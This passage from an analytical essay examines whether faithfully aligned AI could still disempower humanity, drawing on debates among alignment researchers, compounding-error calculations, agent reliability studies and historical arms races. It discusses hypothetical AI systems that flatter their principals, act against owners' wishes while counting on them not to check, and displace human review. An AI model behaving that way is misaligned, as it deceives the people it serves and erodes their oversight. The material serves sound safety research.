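Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also thought that the failures in Critch's stories came from AI systems misaligned with their individual owners. She allowed for two additional problems in a world with many AI systems. Systems loyal to different people might interact in ways that leave all of those people worse off. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, which would make giving up any capability for safety dangerous. She suspected that some loss of capability was unavoidable, so aligned systems would need a significant head start.

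Critch wanted researchers to work on cooperation between AI systems before the problem became acute. Kosoy saw some merit in this but pointed out that people with an aligned AI could ask it to do the research. Even an uncooperative AI would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw a small chance that the others would do the same.

The two boards' table shows how this could work. Suppose one AI commits to keeping human review if, and only if, the other AI has made the same commitment. If both commit, each board gets 3 instead of 2. If the other AI has not committed, the first drops review and its board gets 2, as it would have anyway. The commitment can only help, provided that making it does not itself reduce the board's payoff and each AI can reliably tell whether the other has made it. Kosoy said that these questions needed more research, and claimed only that solving alignment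 might plausibly solve cooperation too.

Her argument concerns the period after people have aligned AI. Shulman thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, among the people developing it. At that stage there is no trustworthy AI to consult, and a race could determine whether there ever will be.

### Keeping power without an agreement

Greenblatt made a different argument from Shulman's. He thought some people would keep power even if nobody managed to coordinate, because they would want to. Shareholders, directors and officials can ask an AI whether a proposed change would leave them powerless, and vote against it if it would. He thought people who run organisations are too savvy to hand control to an AI that serves the organisation's mission and no longer answers to anyone. If a few organisations escaped control anyway, the rest of the world could take them to court, and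 those organisations would probably have only part of the world's resources.

One commenter objected with a simple model. Two teams, each made up of people and AI systems, compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. The people in Team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in Team B ask for the same, but on the condition that they remain in charge. The commenter predicted that Team A would survive and that its people would no longer be in charge.

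Greenblatt replied that the condition barely disadvantages Team B if its AI is faithful. The AI can acquire power in the same way as Team A's and still let the people decide how to use it in the end. If the teams start out equal, Team B therefore has almost a 50% chance of winning.

He then worked out what happens if nobody has solved alignment. Suppose Team B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and it pauses for a month to work on alignment. It then wins the race only if it was more than a month ahead, a probability of 2/6. If a month's work gives it a 50% chance of solving alignment, Team B wins with its people in charge in 1/6 of cases, a third of the earlier figure. In this calculation, the work of making AI faithful greatly reduces Team B's chances, and using a faithful AI reduces them almost no further. The numbers are only illustrative,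 but they show why Greenblatt treats the problem as one of alignment.

The same commenter had a stronger objection, which applies even when the AI is honest. The AI might tell its principal that it can build a successor with a 90% chance of being aligned, and that the successor will beat the competition if it is aligned, and the principal might agree. If principals accepted seven independent gambles like this in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%, even though the AI had warned them truthfully each time. The commenter also expected that establishing whether an AI is aligned would be very expensive, so people who skipped the checks would gain an advantage.

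Greenblatt accepted that everyone could in principle seek power and end up with almost none, but he didn't see a plausible way for it to happen. He doubted, for example, that people would still fail to coordinate if industry were growing so fast that its waste heat was about to boil the oceans. He considered it "pretty plausible" that conflict would kill more than half of humanity during a very rapid transition to advanced AI, even without misalignment, but he thought the survivors would still include people with power.

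Duvenaud partly accepts the general point. He says gradual disempowerment is perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem, because agents aligned with one person or organisation will at some point start working on it themselves.

### Who would ask, and what the AI could answer

Greenblatt had written that if AI systems predicted total human disempowerment under some form of government, "we'll do something else". Kulveit asked who "we" were. He imagined a citizen who consults a helpful and honest AI. It politely confirms that society is on course for disempowerment and says that only a massive reform of government would prevent it. It then offers mental health advice instead of political advice, explaining that it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems loyal to the government are watching.

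The AI in this example honestly gives the citizen the warning that Christiano and Shulman expect, but it withholds the help that would make the warning useful, because it also has to obey its developer and the law. The truthful-adviser argument holds for ordinary people only if their AI is also allowed to help them oppose powerful institutions by legitimate means.

Greenblatt made the narrower claim that at least some people would probably keep power. He could not believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice before their organisations had deluded them. Kulveit doubted that even very powerful people have that much freedom. In his experience, chief executives and prime ministers partly serve the institutions they nominally lead, often without noticing. If so, a leader might hear the advice and still do what the institution rewards.

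Another critic thought there would be no time for advice, because an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to decide thoughtfully would lose to one whose AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds. Greenblatt answered that he wasn't proposing that people approve every decision. An AI that truly represented someone could make all of that person's decisions, and people without such a representative could still ask an AI where things were heading. Asking would cause much less delay, since a board would need the answer only before major changes in who controls the company.

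A commenter on Davidson's post conceded that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers today. Most leaders already have access to good advice, but they don't always follow it.

### Davidson on repeated dealings and handing over decisions

Davidson's main argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that coordination is likely to be fairly easy because governments can regulate companies, only a few companies and states lead in AI, and truthful AI and new technology for making agreements would help. He argues that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would want truthful AI, and that it would tell them they were about to lose power.

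He also thinks the leaders would very likely be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can be stable because the same parties meet again and again. Suppose each of the two boards keeps review for as long as the other does, and drops it for good if the other cheats. A board that cheats gets 4 points instead of 3 in the current round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later one. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average if the boards can expect at least one more round, which they can if every round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another.

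Repetition encourages cooperation only if each side can see what the other has done and no single round can settle the contest. A company that loses some customers this year can retaliate next year, but a country that falls decisively behind in military AI may have no next round. If its leaders expect that, the reason to cooperate disappears. Davidson's claim about repetition is stronger for ordinary commerce than for a race to build the most powerful AI.

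Even if the leaders failed to agree, Davidson thought they could protect themselves. In the worst case, they could have their brains scanned or retreat to a bunker while AI systems competed fiercely, then return and take control of whatever their own systems had won. This would preserve the leaders' power but do nothing for everyone else. Davidson considers a concentration of power among a few people much more likely than the disempowerment of all.

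Davidson also rejects the idea that people should regret handing decisions to AI. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could do better on all three counts. He compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks that keeping control from AI known to be aligned could be a grave mistake. He judges the decisions by whether they are good for people and what people would have wanted.

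An owner with an excellent manager still has power if the owner can replace the manager or change the company's goals. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would keep that ability only in name. So the two sides disagree more about whether the people who delegate could still change course than about delegation itself.

Davidson adds that because the process is gradual, people could study it as it unfolded and respond with the help of powerful AI. He contrasts this with a coup or an AI takeover, where it may be too late to respond once the danger is obvious. If everyone were about to lose everything, they would all have a very strong incentive to act, but this is reassuring only if they notice the loss while they can still reverse it.

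### When people prefer flattery

The truthful-adviser argument assumes that people will use truthful advisers. Davidson himself questioned this assumption when he tried to make the best case that people could be disempowered even if researchers solve alignment.

He imagines a world in which truthful AI makes its developers look bad, for instance by pointing out the harm their products do. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, so companies sell that. Governments want AI that justifies their competitive policies. If a company won't admit, even internally, that its AI isn't truthful, its owners and staff also lose access to honest advice. When catastrophe approaches, nobody hears a warning, although developers know how to build an AI that would give one.

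Some people would still want the truth. They could build AI that shares their values and let it invest for them, which might preserve their share of the world's wealth. But Davidson supposes that their share is below 1%. They would lose a public vote on how to use the resources of space, and most people would treat their arguments as attacks.

Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still did not think the danger was large. AI has to be truthful on matters that people can check, and that truthfulness might carry over to matters they can't. Employees of AI companies have strong reasons to want honest advice, and a company could use a truthful model internally while selling a flattering one. He also doubted that customers' dislike of the truth would stop every AI from warning them about disempowerment.

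A flatterer deceives its principal, so the AI systems in this scenario are not faithful. The scenario is therefore consistent with the claim that faithful AI would prevent disempowerment, but it casts doubt on the assumption that competition would lead people to choose faithful AI once they could build it. A customer who buys a flattering adviser may also harm others, because each voter or official who hears no warning makes a collective response less likely.

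### The odds people gave

In 2021, Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more. In such a race, two or more cultures would each gradually reduce their control over their technology and the safety of what it does. He put the chance that a single power takes over the world at no more than about 3%. Both figures were well below what he would have said about three years earlier, because AI researchers had begun to discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. When he asked Shulman for a percentage, Shulman gave none, but said that reasonably effective alignment of each AI with its principal seemed to remove "a supermajority of the risk".

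Davidson guessed in 2025 that all humans being disempowered even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Another commenter on gradual disempowerment was more worried, and gave a roughly 40% probability to an outcome in the range of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy.

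These are personal judgements about different events, and none comes from a model or a count of past cases. Critch's 10% includes races in which the AI systems may be badly misaligned, so it is not an estimate of how often faithful ones would fail. The 40% includes outcomes in which a few people keep all the power, which Davidson counts on the other side of his comparison. Only Davidson's guess isolates the case in which the AI is aligned and every human still loses power, and it is a ratio rather than a probability.

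## How faithful an AI must be, and to whom

The third premise of the disempowerment argument is that each AI does what its own principal asks. Critch's automated chief executive seems to satisfy it, since it honestly warns its board about dropping their review meetings and then obeys. Christiano calls this AI plainly misaligned, while Critch calls it "highly aligned". Both are describing the same events, so at least part of their dispute is about what "aligned" means.

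### The automated chief executive

Vanessa Kosoy said that the AI systems in Critch's stories were misaligned with their owners. Critch asked whether she was inferring this from the bad ending or could point to a particular decision that a system made against its owner. Großmann gives a reason to look at the decision rather than the outcome. Courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time, and he thinks people should judge alignment the same way. In his example, an AI in the year 2000 invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the invention fits what people want and know at the time. If transformers do severe harm decades later, that doesn't make the AI of 2000 misaligned.

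By this test, the AI did nothing wrong when it gave up the meetings, because it had warned the board honestly and the board ordered it to go ahead. Its faithfulness depends on how it decides afterwards. Suppose it must either close a factory or accept a lower profit, and it no longer knows what the directors would say. It may guess wrong and still be faithful, since it was trying to do what they want. If it closes the factory knowing that they would object, and relies on them not to ask, it is misaligned with them. In Christiano's own examples, the AI also knows that people would object. One AI takes a person's belongings and keeps them unless the owner checks on it every day. Another does good only when someone can check, although it understands that its actions will lead to that person's death.

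His verdict is right for AI like that. But we can't tell from Critch's description whether the chief executive is like that, because he says only that it makes more compromises the board wishes were unnecessary.

The story needs an AI with some shortcomings, unless review serves a purpose besides catching errors, such as keeping the directors familiar enough with the business to take it back. In the two boards' table, both boards end up with 2 points instead of 3 when they drop review, because review catches errors. If the AI never made an error that its board would want to catch, and review had no other purpose, dropping it would just save both companies time. An honest and obedient AI can still make such errors.

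The commenter who distinguished quick reviews from laborious ones guessed that Christiano expects reviews to become much harder as AI grows more capable. The commenter also guessed that Critch expects reviews to stay quick and easy, but thinks companies will drop them anyway because even a short delay loses business. Another commenter concluded that if quick reviews are enough, people might stay safe through constant vigilance, provided that regulators and monitoring stop competition from eliminating the reviews. Christiano thinks it is nearly always easier to fix the AI itself.

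Christiano also found the story hard to reconcile with Critch's earlier claim that reliability is almost the only thing that decides whether companies use a technology. In the story, companies adopt AI that serves them less reliably, and their shareholders eventually receive no profits. Critch replied that companies need reliability only up to a threshold. He expects them to settle for AI reliable enough to give its owner an edge over competitors, which is a lower standard than AI would have to meet for the economy to keep humanity alive. This explains why companies might accept harm to outsiders, but not why shareholders would have bought AI that leaves them without profits, since that AI fails even the lower standard.

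### One error in ten thousand

Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and he had the impression that Christiano was treating it as a yes-or-no matter. Christiano replied that he was happy to speak of degrees, but that the systems in the story were still very misaligned. Critch thinks it unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to 1. His example is that 1 raised to the power of one million is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the same power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each of an AI's decisions had a 99.99% chance of matching its board's wishes, the chance that a million in a row all matched them would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

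The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. If instead there is a 0.9999 chance that the AI understands its board completely, the chance that all million decisions are right is at least 0.9999. The calculation also counts a single error as total failure. On average the AI would make a hundred errors in a million decisions, and most companies could survive that many if someone noticed them in time.

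*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which examines how AI agents go wrong on long tasks, uses the same formula only as a baseline. The formula gives an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time a less than even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. But the agent may recover from an error, and dependence between steps can make the true probability much higher or lower than the baseline.

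Correction can change the result enormously. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small OpenAI model to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. For every move, their system asked the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since those were more often wrong.

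They also give a formula for the effect of voting. If one answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, then the answer that first gets k votes ahead is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With Critch's figure of 0.9999, a lead of two votes raises the chance of a million steps without an error from 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to about 99%.

The puzzle was a favourable case, however, because every position had one correct move and the instructions told the model which strategy to follow. The formula also requires independent votes and a model that is right more than half the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead reduces its accuracy to 23%. Copies of an automated chief executive would probably all misunderstand how much the directors care about a factory town in the same way, so voting would make them wrong more consistently.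 Errors clustered even in the puzzle, where one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Outside such puzzles, AI agents have not been good at correcting themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. It is less clear how errors build up over a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the work. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026 he concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

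*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that results on a collection of different tasks cannot show this. If some tasks are riskier than others, the riskiest fail early and the safer ones remain, so the average risk appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Running the same task many times would help to separate the two explanations. All of this evidence concerns competence at set tasks, and an AI could be good at those and still misjudge what its principal wants.

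### Who corrects the AI

Suppose the chief executive goes off course in one decision out of 10,000, and each decision it then makes has a 1% chance of alerting someone who corrects it. In a million decisions it would go off course about a hundred times, for about a hundred decisions each time, and would be on course 99% of the time. With the same error rate but nobody to correct it, it would go off course after 10,000 decisions on average and stay there.

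This supports Critch's story better than his own calculation does. The board corrects errors at its meetings, and competition removes those meetings even if the AI is no more prone to error than before.

AI might correct its own misalignment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects that during the years any disempowerment would take, people would have millions of superintelligent systems working on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans. Systems that were already fairly well aligned would make progress, and each improvement would help with the next, while badly misaligned systems would make little progress. Davidson thinks the disempowerment thesis is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, a middle state that might not last. He allows that it could, for example if people solved the technical problem but chose not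 to make AI truthful. Critch doubted that rough alignment is enough for such self-correction to work.

Self-correction also makes an AI more faithful to the principal it already has. If a company's AI gets better at serving the company, that doesn't help people whose interests conflict with the company's.

Großmann argues that near-perfect alignment may not be enough because rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and because competition may favour systems that depart from their targets. The second reason is more relevant to disempowerment. Errors that each favour someone different do damage but don't shift control in any particular direction. A small bias towards whatever helps a company win could, and people might overlook it because each decision would look reasonable.

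### Institutions as principals

Commenting on Davidson's post, Kulveit said he assumes that AI in institutions will serve the institutions' interests, not those of the people nominally in charge. He had pointed out elsewhere that organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. He thinks people are likely to lose power if AI is aligned to organisations, because organisations are much less closely tied to human interests than they seem.

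Kulveit gave the example of the United States government. If its AI serves the state in general, no human has real power over the AI, and officials merely approve what it decides. If the AI serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that.

Davidson asked what would make the AI loyal to the state at the expense of the people who run it, and why those people wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

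One answer to the first question is that constitutions are designed to prevent any one person from redirecting the state. A president who noticed the problem might need the legislature, the courts and several agencies to agree to change the AI's goals. That makes it harder for one person to seize power, but also harder to reverse a mistake. The officials could still change the goals together, so this obstacle is another problem of cooperation.

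The second question is harder for Kulveit. An AI that faithfully followed a democratic constitution would have to help hold elections and then obey the winners, even if they had promised to reduce its authority. His two alternatives leave this possibility out. For people to lose control, the AI would have to put something like the state's revenue or survival above its laws. An agency could introduce that aim gradually through the results it measured and rewarded, without any legislature choosing it. But the AI would then be misaligned with the state as the law defines it. Or the AI might obey every law while elections decided less and less, much as kings kept their titles after losing their power.

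Greenblatt made a similar argument about companies. He accepted that people would be in trouble if every AI served something like a charity's mission as literally as possible. But he argued that a company's official purpose is to benefit its shareholders, who don't benefit from being dead or powerless. He thought democratic governments had comparable protections. The argument about companies applies only to people who own shares.

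Sometimes the principals themselves are the problem. Critch imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction comes to care more about efficiency, in steps too small to prompt the cultures' leaders to meet and regulate it. The faction's methods put its culture ahead, so the other culture allows a similar faction to grow to keep up. Critch says the faction's members are misaligned with humanity's survival, but their technology is aligned with them. In this case, aligning the AI better with its users would not help anyone else.

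### What the word settles in advance

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation between two things, and that researchers disagree about both of them. They describe three ideals:

- Task reliability: the AI does what its developers or users want it to do.
- Social judiciousness: the AI, as people actually use it, does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
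- Takeover avoidance: a very capable AI does not aim at undesirable effects in the world.

Pursuing one ideal can work against another. Teaching a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation. But people who fear an AI takeover may object, because the same training also makes a misaligned model more competent.

Whether aligned AI could disempower people depends largely on which ideal of alignment is used. AI that is aligned in the sense of task reliability could do so, because companies may want things that are bad for everyone else. Social judiciousness rules this out by definition, since disempowerment is an undesirable trend and any AI that contributed to it would be misaligned. Takeover avoidance leaves the question open, because an AI could contribute to disempowerment without aiming at it.

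The answer also depends on the principal. The table shows whether people in general could lose their influence even if every AI were faithful.

| What every AI faithfully serves | Could people in general lose their influence? |
|---|---|
| Its own user, with one AI for each person | Open: the AI systems may fail to reach agreements, or users may have too little to bargain with |
| The owners or directors of a firm | Open, and other people are at greater risk than the owners |
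| A firm's growth, as an aim that no person can change | True by definition if such firms hold the power |
| The people who hold office in a state | Open, and other people are at greater risk than the officials |
| A state's constitution and laws | Open: it depends on how much power the laws give citizens in practice |
| A state's survival, as an aim that no person can change | True by definition if such states hold the power |
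| Humanity's welfare | Open: people could be well off without having any influence |
| Humanity's welfare and its influence over the future | False by definition |

If no one can change what an AI pursues, people have already lost control of it, even without competition. The question is then how its aim became fixed and who allowed that. At the other extreme, the claim that AI aligned with humanity's influence would protect that influence is true by definition, but it doesn't help predict what companies and governments will build. The real dispute is about AI that serves users, owners, officials or laws.

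### Two philosophical arguments from 2026

Travis LaCroix argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment is "always relative and always partial". A system can have a well-specified objective, be open to inspection and still serve one group at the expense of another. He also rejects "the values of humanity" as a target, because the more people one includes, the fewer values they all share, until only vague ones such as justice and welfare remain. That conclusion is too strong when the concern is disempowerment, because people who agree on little else may each want enough influence to protect their own interests. An AI could help preserve that influence without ranking people's other wishes, although people would still have to settle how much influence each person gets.

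LaCroix also argues that for sufficiently complex aims it is impossible in principle to measure how misaligned a system is, because a measure would need a formal statement of the true aim. Anyone who had a reliable measure could also use it to design a better objective. If LaCroix is right, Critch's scale would be useless in the cases that matter most. But directors can measure alignment without formalising their aims. They can pick a hundred of the AI's decisions at random, study each one closely and count how many they would have made differently. This is slow and expensive, so competition could push them to stop doing it.

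It could still mislead them if the AI had changed what they want. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI influences the values by which people later judge it. Directors who had relied on its reports for ten years might have come to share its view of factory towns, and would then find little to object to.

Großmann's main argument against relying on alignment is that it "does not compose", meaning that aligned systems can form an unaligned group. In one experiment he cites, Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude. Teams of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, by De Marzo and colleagues, pressure to conform drove a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each held by default. Großmann admits that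 none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

Even without these experiments, Parfit's example of the two parents shows that individuals can each succeed by their own standards and fail together. But the example establishes only that faithful agents may produce a bad result. Buyers and sellers often have loyal agents and both gain from the deal, so one still needs to know how often such failures happen and whether people lose control as a result.

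### What is left once the words are clear

Davidson and Kulveit still partly disagreed after Kulveit clarified that he meant AI aligned with its developer. With such AI, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. He was less certain about AI that badly resolved conflicts between its developer's wants and hid this.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that requiring some misalignment is a very weak condition, since today's AI systems are not aligned. The objection is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but making it means giving up the claim that faithful AI would be enough to cause it. Davidson agreed that ordinary competition could push people to hand over decisions to misaligned AI. He and Kulveit still disagree about whether the people who run companies and states control them enough to change what their AI serves.

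## Arms races between states

States have long built weapons against each other, so there is plenty of evidence on whether they match their rivals (premise 2 of the disempowerment argument) and whether they fail to agree to hold back (premise 4). It is harder to establish whether the ministers, officers and officials who ran these races were faithful agents.

### The security dilemma

Two states may each want only to keep what they have and still arm against each other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises, and that states face a security dilemma: many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Unlike bars on a house's windows, which alarm only burglars, the navy that protected Britain's shipping could also raid any country with a coast and cut off its trade.

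Jervis compares the problem to two games. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who stay together catch a stag, the result they all like best. If one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Only distrust can spoil the hunt, so an honest adviser who establishes that everyone wants the stag may solve the problem. Such advice is not enough in the other game, the prisoner's dilemma that trapped the two boards. The truthful-adviser argument is therefore stronger for states that arm out of fear than for states that hope to get ahead. But even in frightened states, leaders who are content today cannot bind their successors.

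Loyal advisers can also overlook the best option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but the memorandum favoured building because this was still preferable to letting Russia build alone. It never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. Whoever wrote it seems to have been serving Britain as well as he could.

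### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with a pair of equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets them out as follows, where x and y are the arms of two countries and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those arms grow:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

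The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much the cost of its existing arms restrains each country. Standing grievances, g and h, make a country arm even against an unarmed rival.

Suppose cost and grievance are both 1 on each side. If neither country reacts to the other, each stops arming at a level of 1, where cost cancels out grievance. If both react with a strength of 0.5, they stop at 2 each, because the reaction then adds 1, the grievance adds 1 and the cost subtracts 2. A stronger reaction has a much larger effect:

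| Strength of reaction on both sides | Level at which each country's arms settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.2 | Never |

With a reaction of 1.2, arms grow by 3 units a year when each country has 10, and by 21 units a year when each has 100. In general, the race settles only if a times b is greater than k times l.

If a country's safety depends only on how its arms compare with its rival's, the two countries are no safer with 2 units of arms each than with 1 each, and they spend twice as much. That would make the race a collective-action failure, but this doesn't follow from the equations alone, because they don't include what the arms are worth to anyone.

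Smith notes that a race among three countries can be unstable even if every pair of them would be stable alone. For example, two countries that react to each other with a strength of 0.6 settle at 2.5 each. If a third joins and each country reacts that strongly to each of the others, the total reaction is 1.2 and the race never settles.

Richardson wrote that his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Faithful advisers would help leaders to think, but leaders who have thought carefully may still decide to match a rival's arms. Statistical support for the model is also weak. Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence of the stable reactions Richardson described. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Even when two countries'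 military spending rises together, the cause may be a powerful arms industry in each or a shared fear of a third country, so finding out why governments armed requires studying particular races.

### Britain and Germany before 1914

Germany began a large naval programme with laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Its designer, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted two large warships for every three British ones, according to Dirk Bönker's *The Making of a Naval Race* (1914-1918-online). Tirpitz expected such a fleet to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. According to Seligmann's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016), he reckoned that Britain would need at least 90 battleships to be sure of beating 60 German ones, and that it could neither pay for nor crew so many.

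Tirpitz was wrong, because Britain built more ships than Germany and kept making them bigger and faster. When war came in 1914, Britain had completed or begun 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers, the most powerful warships of the time, and Germany 26. The ratio was about 1.7 to 1, worse for Germany than the 1.5 to 1 Tirpitz had planned. Britain matched its rival, as premise 2 predicts, and then exceeded it.

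Both countries would have saved money by keeping the same ratio with fewer ships. They discussed limits several times, including when the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912. But Britain wanted a cheaper way to stay clearly superior, and Tirpitz had built the fleet to challenge that superiority. The race was only partly a security dilemma, because Germany wanted to change the balance of power. There may have been no agreement that both governments would have preferred to competing.

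Tirpitz was probably not a faithful agent of the German government. Several chancellors sought an agreement, and most civilian foreign policy officials supported them, but Tirpitz was powerful enough to block it. If his principal was the emperor, who loved the fleet, the case for his loyalty is stronger. But Bönker also says that German naval leaders struggled to admit they had lost the race, although clear-headed observers could see this almost from the start. Shipbuilders and their allies in politics and the press had their own reasons to continue the race.

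The main British test is the naval scare of 1909. The government had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18. Then reports arrived that Germany was secretly ordering ships early and might have 17, or even 21. The public demanded eight new British ships at once. Cabinet ministers David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill opposed a large programme, but the Admiralty persuaded the cabinet that its information was reliable, though the feared acceleration never took place.

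Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* blames the naval scare on H. H. Mulliner, managing director of an arms company short of work. From 1906 he warned the Admiralty that the German arms manufacturer Krupp was secretly expanding. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, doubts that Mulliner mattered so much. The Admiralty had known about Krupp's expansion since 1905, and the controller of the navy answered Mulliner's letter by asking for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". British naval attachés had also toured the German shipyards. One calculated that the yards could build nine of the largest battleships, three large armoured cruisers and many smaller ships in two years and nine months.

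If Seligmann is right, the Admiralty was sincere about the danger but wrong about what Germany was doing, and its error resembles that of the honest but mistaken advisers in the Flash War. Some historians think the Admiralty used the scare to get a larger budget and was more worried about France and Russia. Seligmann replies that Britain stationed all 32 of its latest battleships in the North Sea, facing Germany. Bönker takes a middle position, arguing that other rivals and Britain's global commitments drove its naval policy until after 1906, and that Germany became a primary concern only later.

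Neither country lost control of its government through the race. Britain's parliament raised taxes to pay for the ships, and a growing number of German critics argued for spending on the army instead. The two countries also never reached an agreement that repaired the damage from the race. Churchill Archives Centre notes that relations were considerably better by 1913, with Britain safely ahead, but both countries kept building ships.

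### The American and Soviet nuclear build-up

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The American armed services disagreed widely about it, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA. In a 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 of these missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Even the lower figure was too high, and the United States had probably been ahead since 1959.

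Bird and Bird observe that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. Politicians used leaked estimates against President Eisenhower, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about mass production of missiles. In August 1960, the first fully successful American spy satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Over the following year, analysts used satellite photographs to examine the suspected missile sites and found that most of the missiles did not exist.

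Self-interest doesn't explain the whole error. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) concedes that official estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It blames the impression that Soviet advances made on everyone, including the estimators. The CIA was judging its own work, but a *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's historical records used a range of 140 to 200 Soviet missiles for mid-1961, so the mistake was not confined to the Air Force.

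The years after 1961 are a more useful precedent, because both sides kept building even when the United States had much better information. A later estimate in the State Department records put the number of Soviet launchers at 205–235 in mid-1964 and predicted 250–350 a year later. By the mid-1980s, the two countries together had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads of all kinds. False estimates may have sped up the American programme around 1960, but they can't explain the next 25 years of building. But the armed services and arms makers had an interest in new weapons throughout that period, so the race doesn't show what wholly faithful agents would have done.

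From the late 1960s to 1986, the American stockpile fell from a peak of about 31,000 warheads to about 23,000, while the Soviet one grew from under 10,000 to about 40,000. So the two sides were not simply matching each other's numbers. The United States was replacing many older weapons with more accurate ones, and it needed only enough warheads to survive a first strike and destroy the attacker. A principal may therefore accept a rival's lead when more weapons of the same kind would gain it little.

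Both countries spent heavily and lived with the risk of annihilation. It is less certain that both were worse off than they could have been, since some people credit nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war. Neither country lost the ability to govern itself by building them. Unlike Britain and Germany, they eventually reversed much of the build-up, and by the mid-2020s their military stockpiles had fallen to roughly 8,000 warheads in total.

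### The dispute over whether arms races lead to war

A state can lose its independence in a war, so an arms race that made war more likely could threaten control indirectly. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined serious disputes between major powers. He multiplied the growth rates of the two sides' military spending before each dispute, which gives a high figure only if both were arming quickly at the same time. Wallace found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed such a race became wars (82%), compared with 3 of the 71 disputes that did not (about 4%).

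Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, criticised how Wallace had classified cases and calculated his index, and could not reproduce his result for disputes between 1816 and 1970. The world wars pose a particular difficulty, because if each pair of enemies in 1914 counts as a separate case, a single war can look like several confirmations.

*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample, 1997) retested the claim with different measures and sets of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant in every test, and leaving out the pairs of disputing countries from the world wars made little difference. Sample also found that many arms races that both Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful involved countries that were at war with each other within five years.

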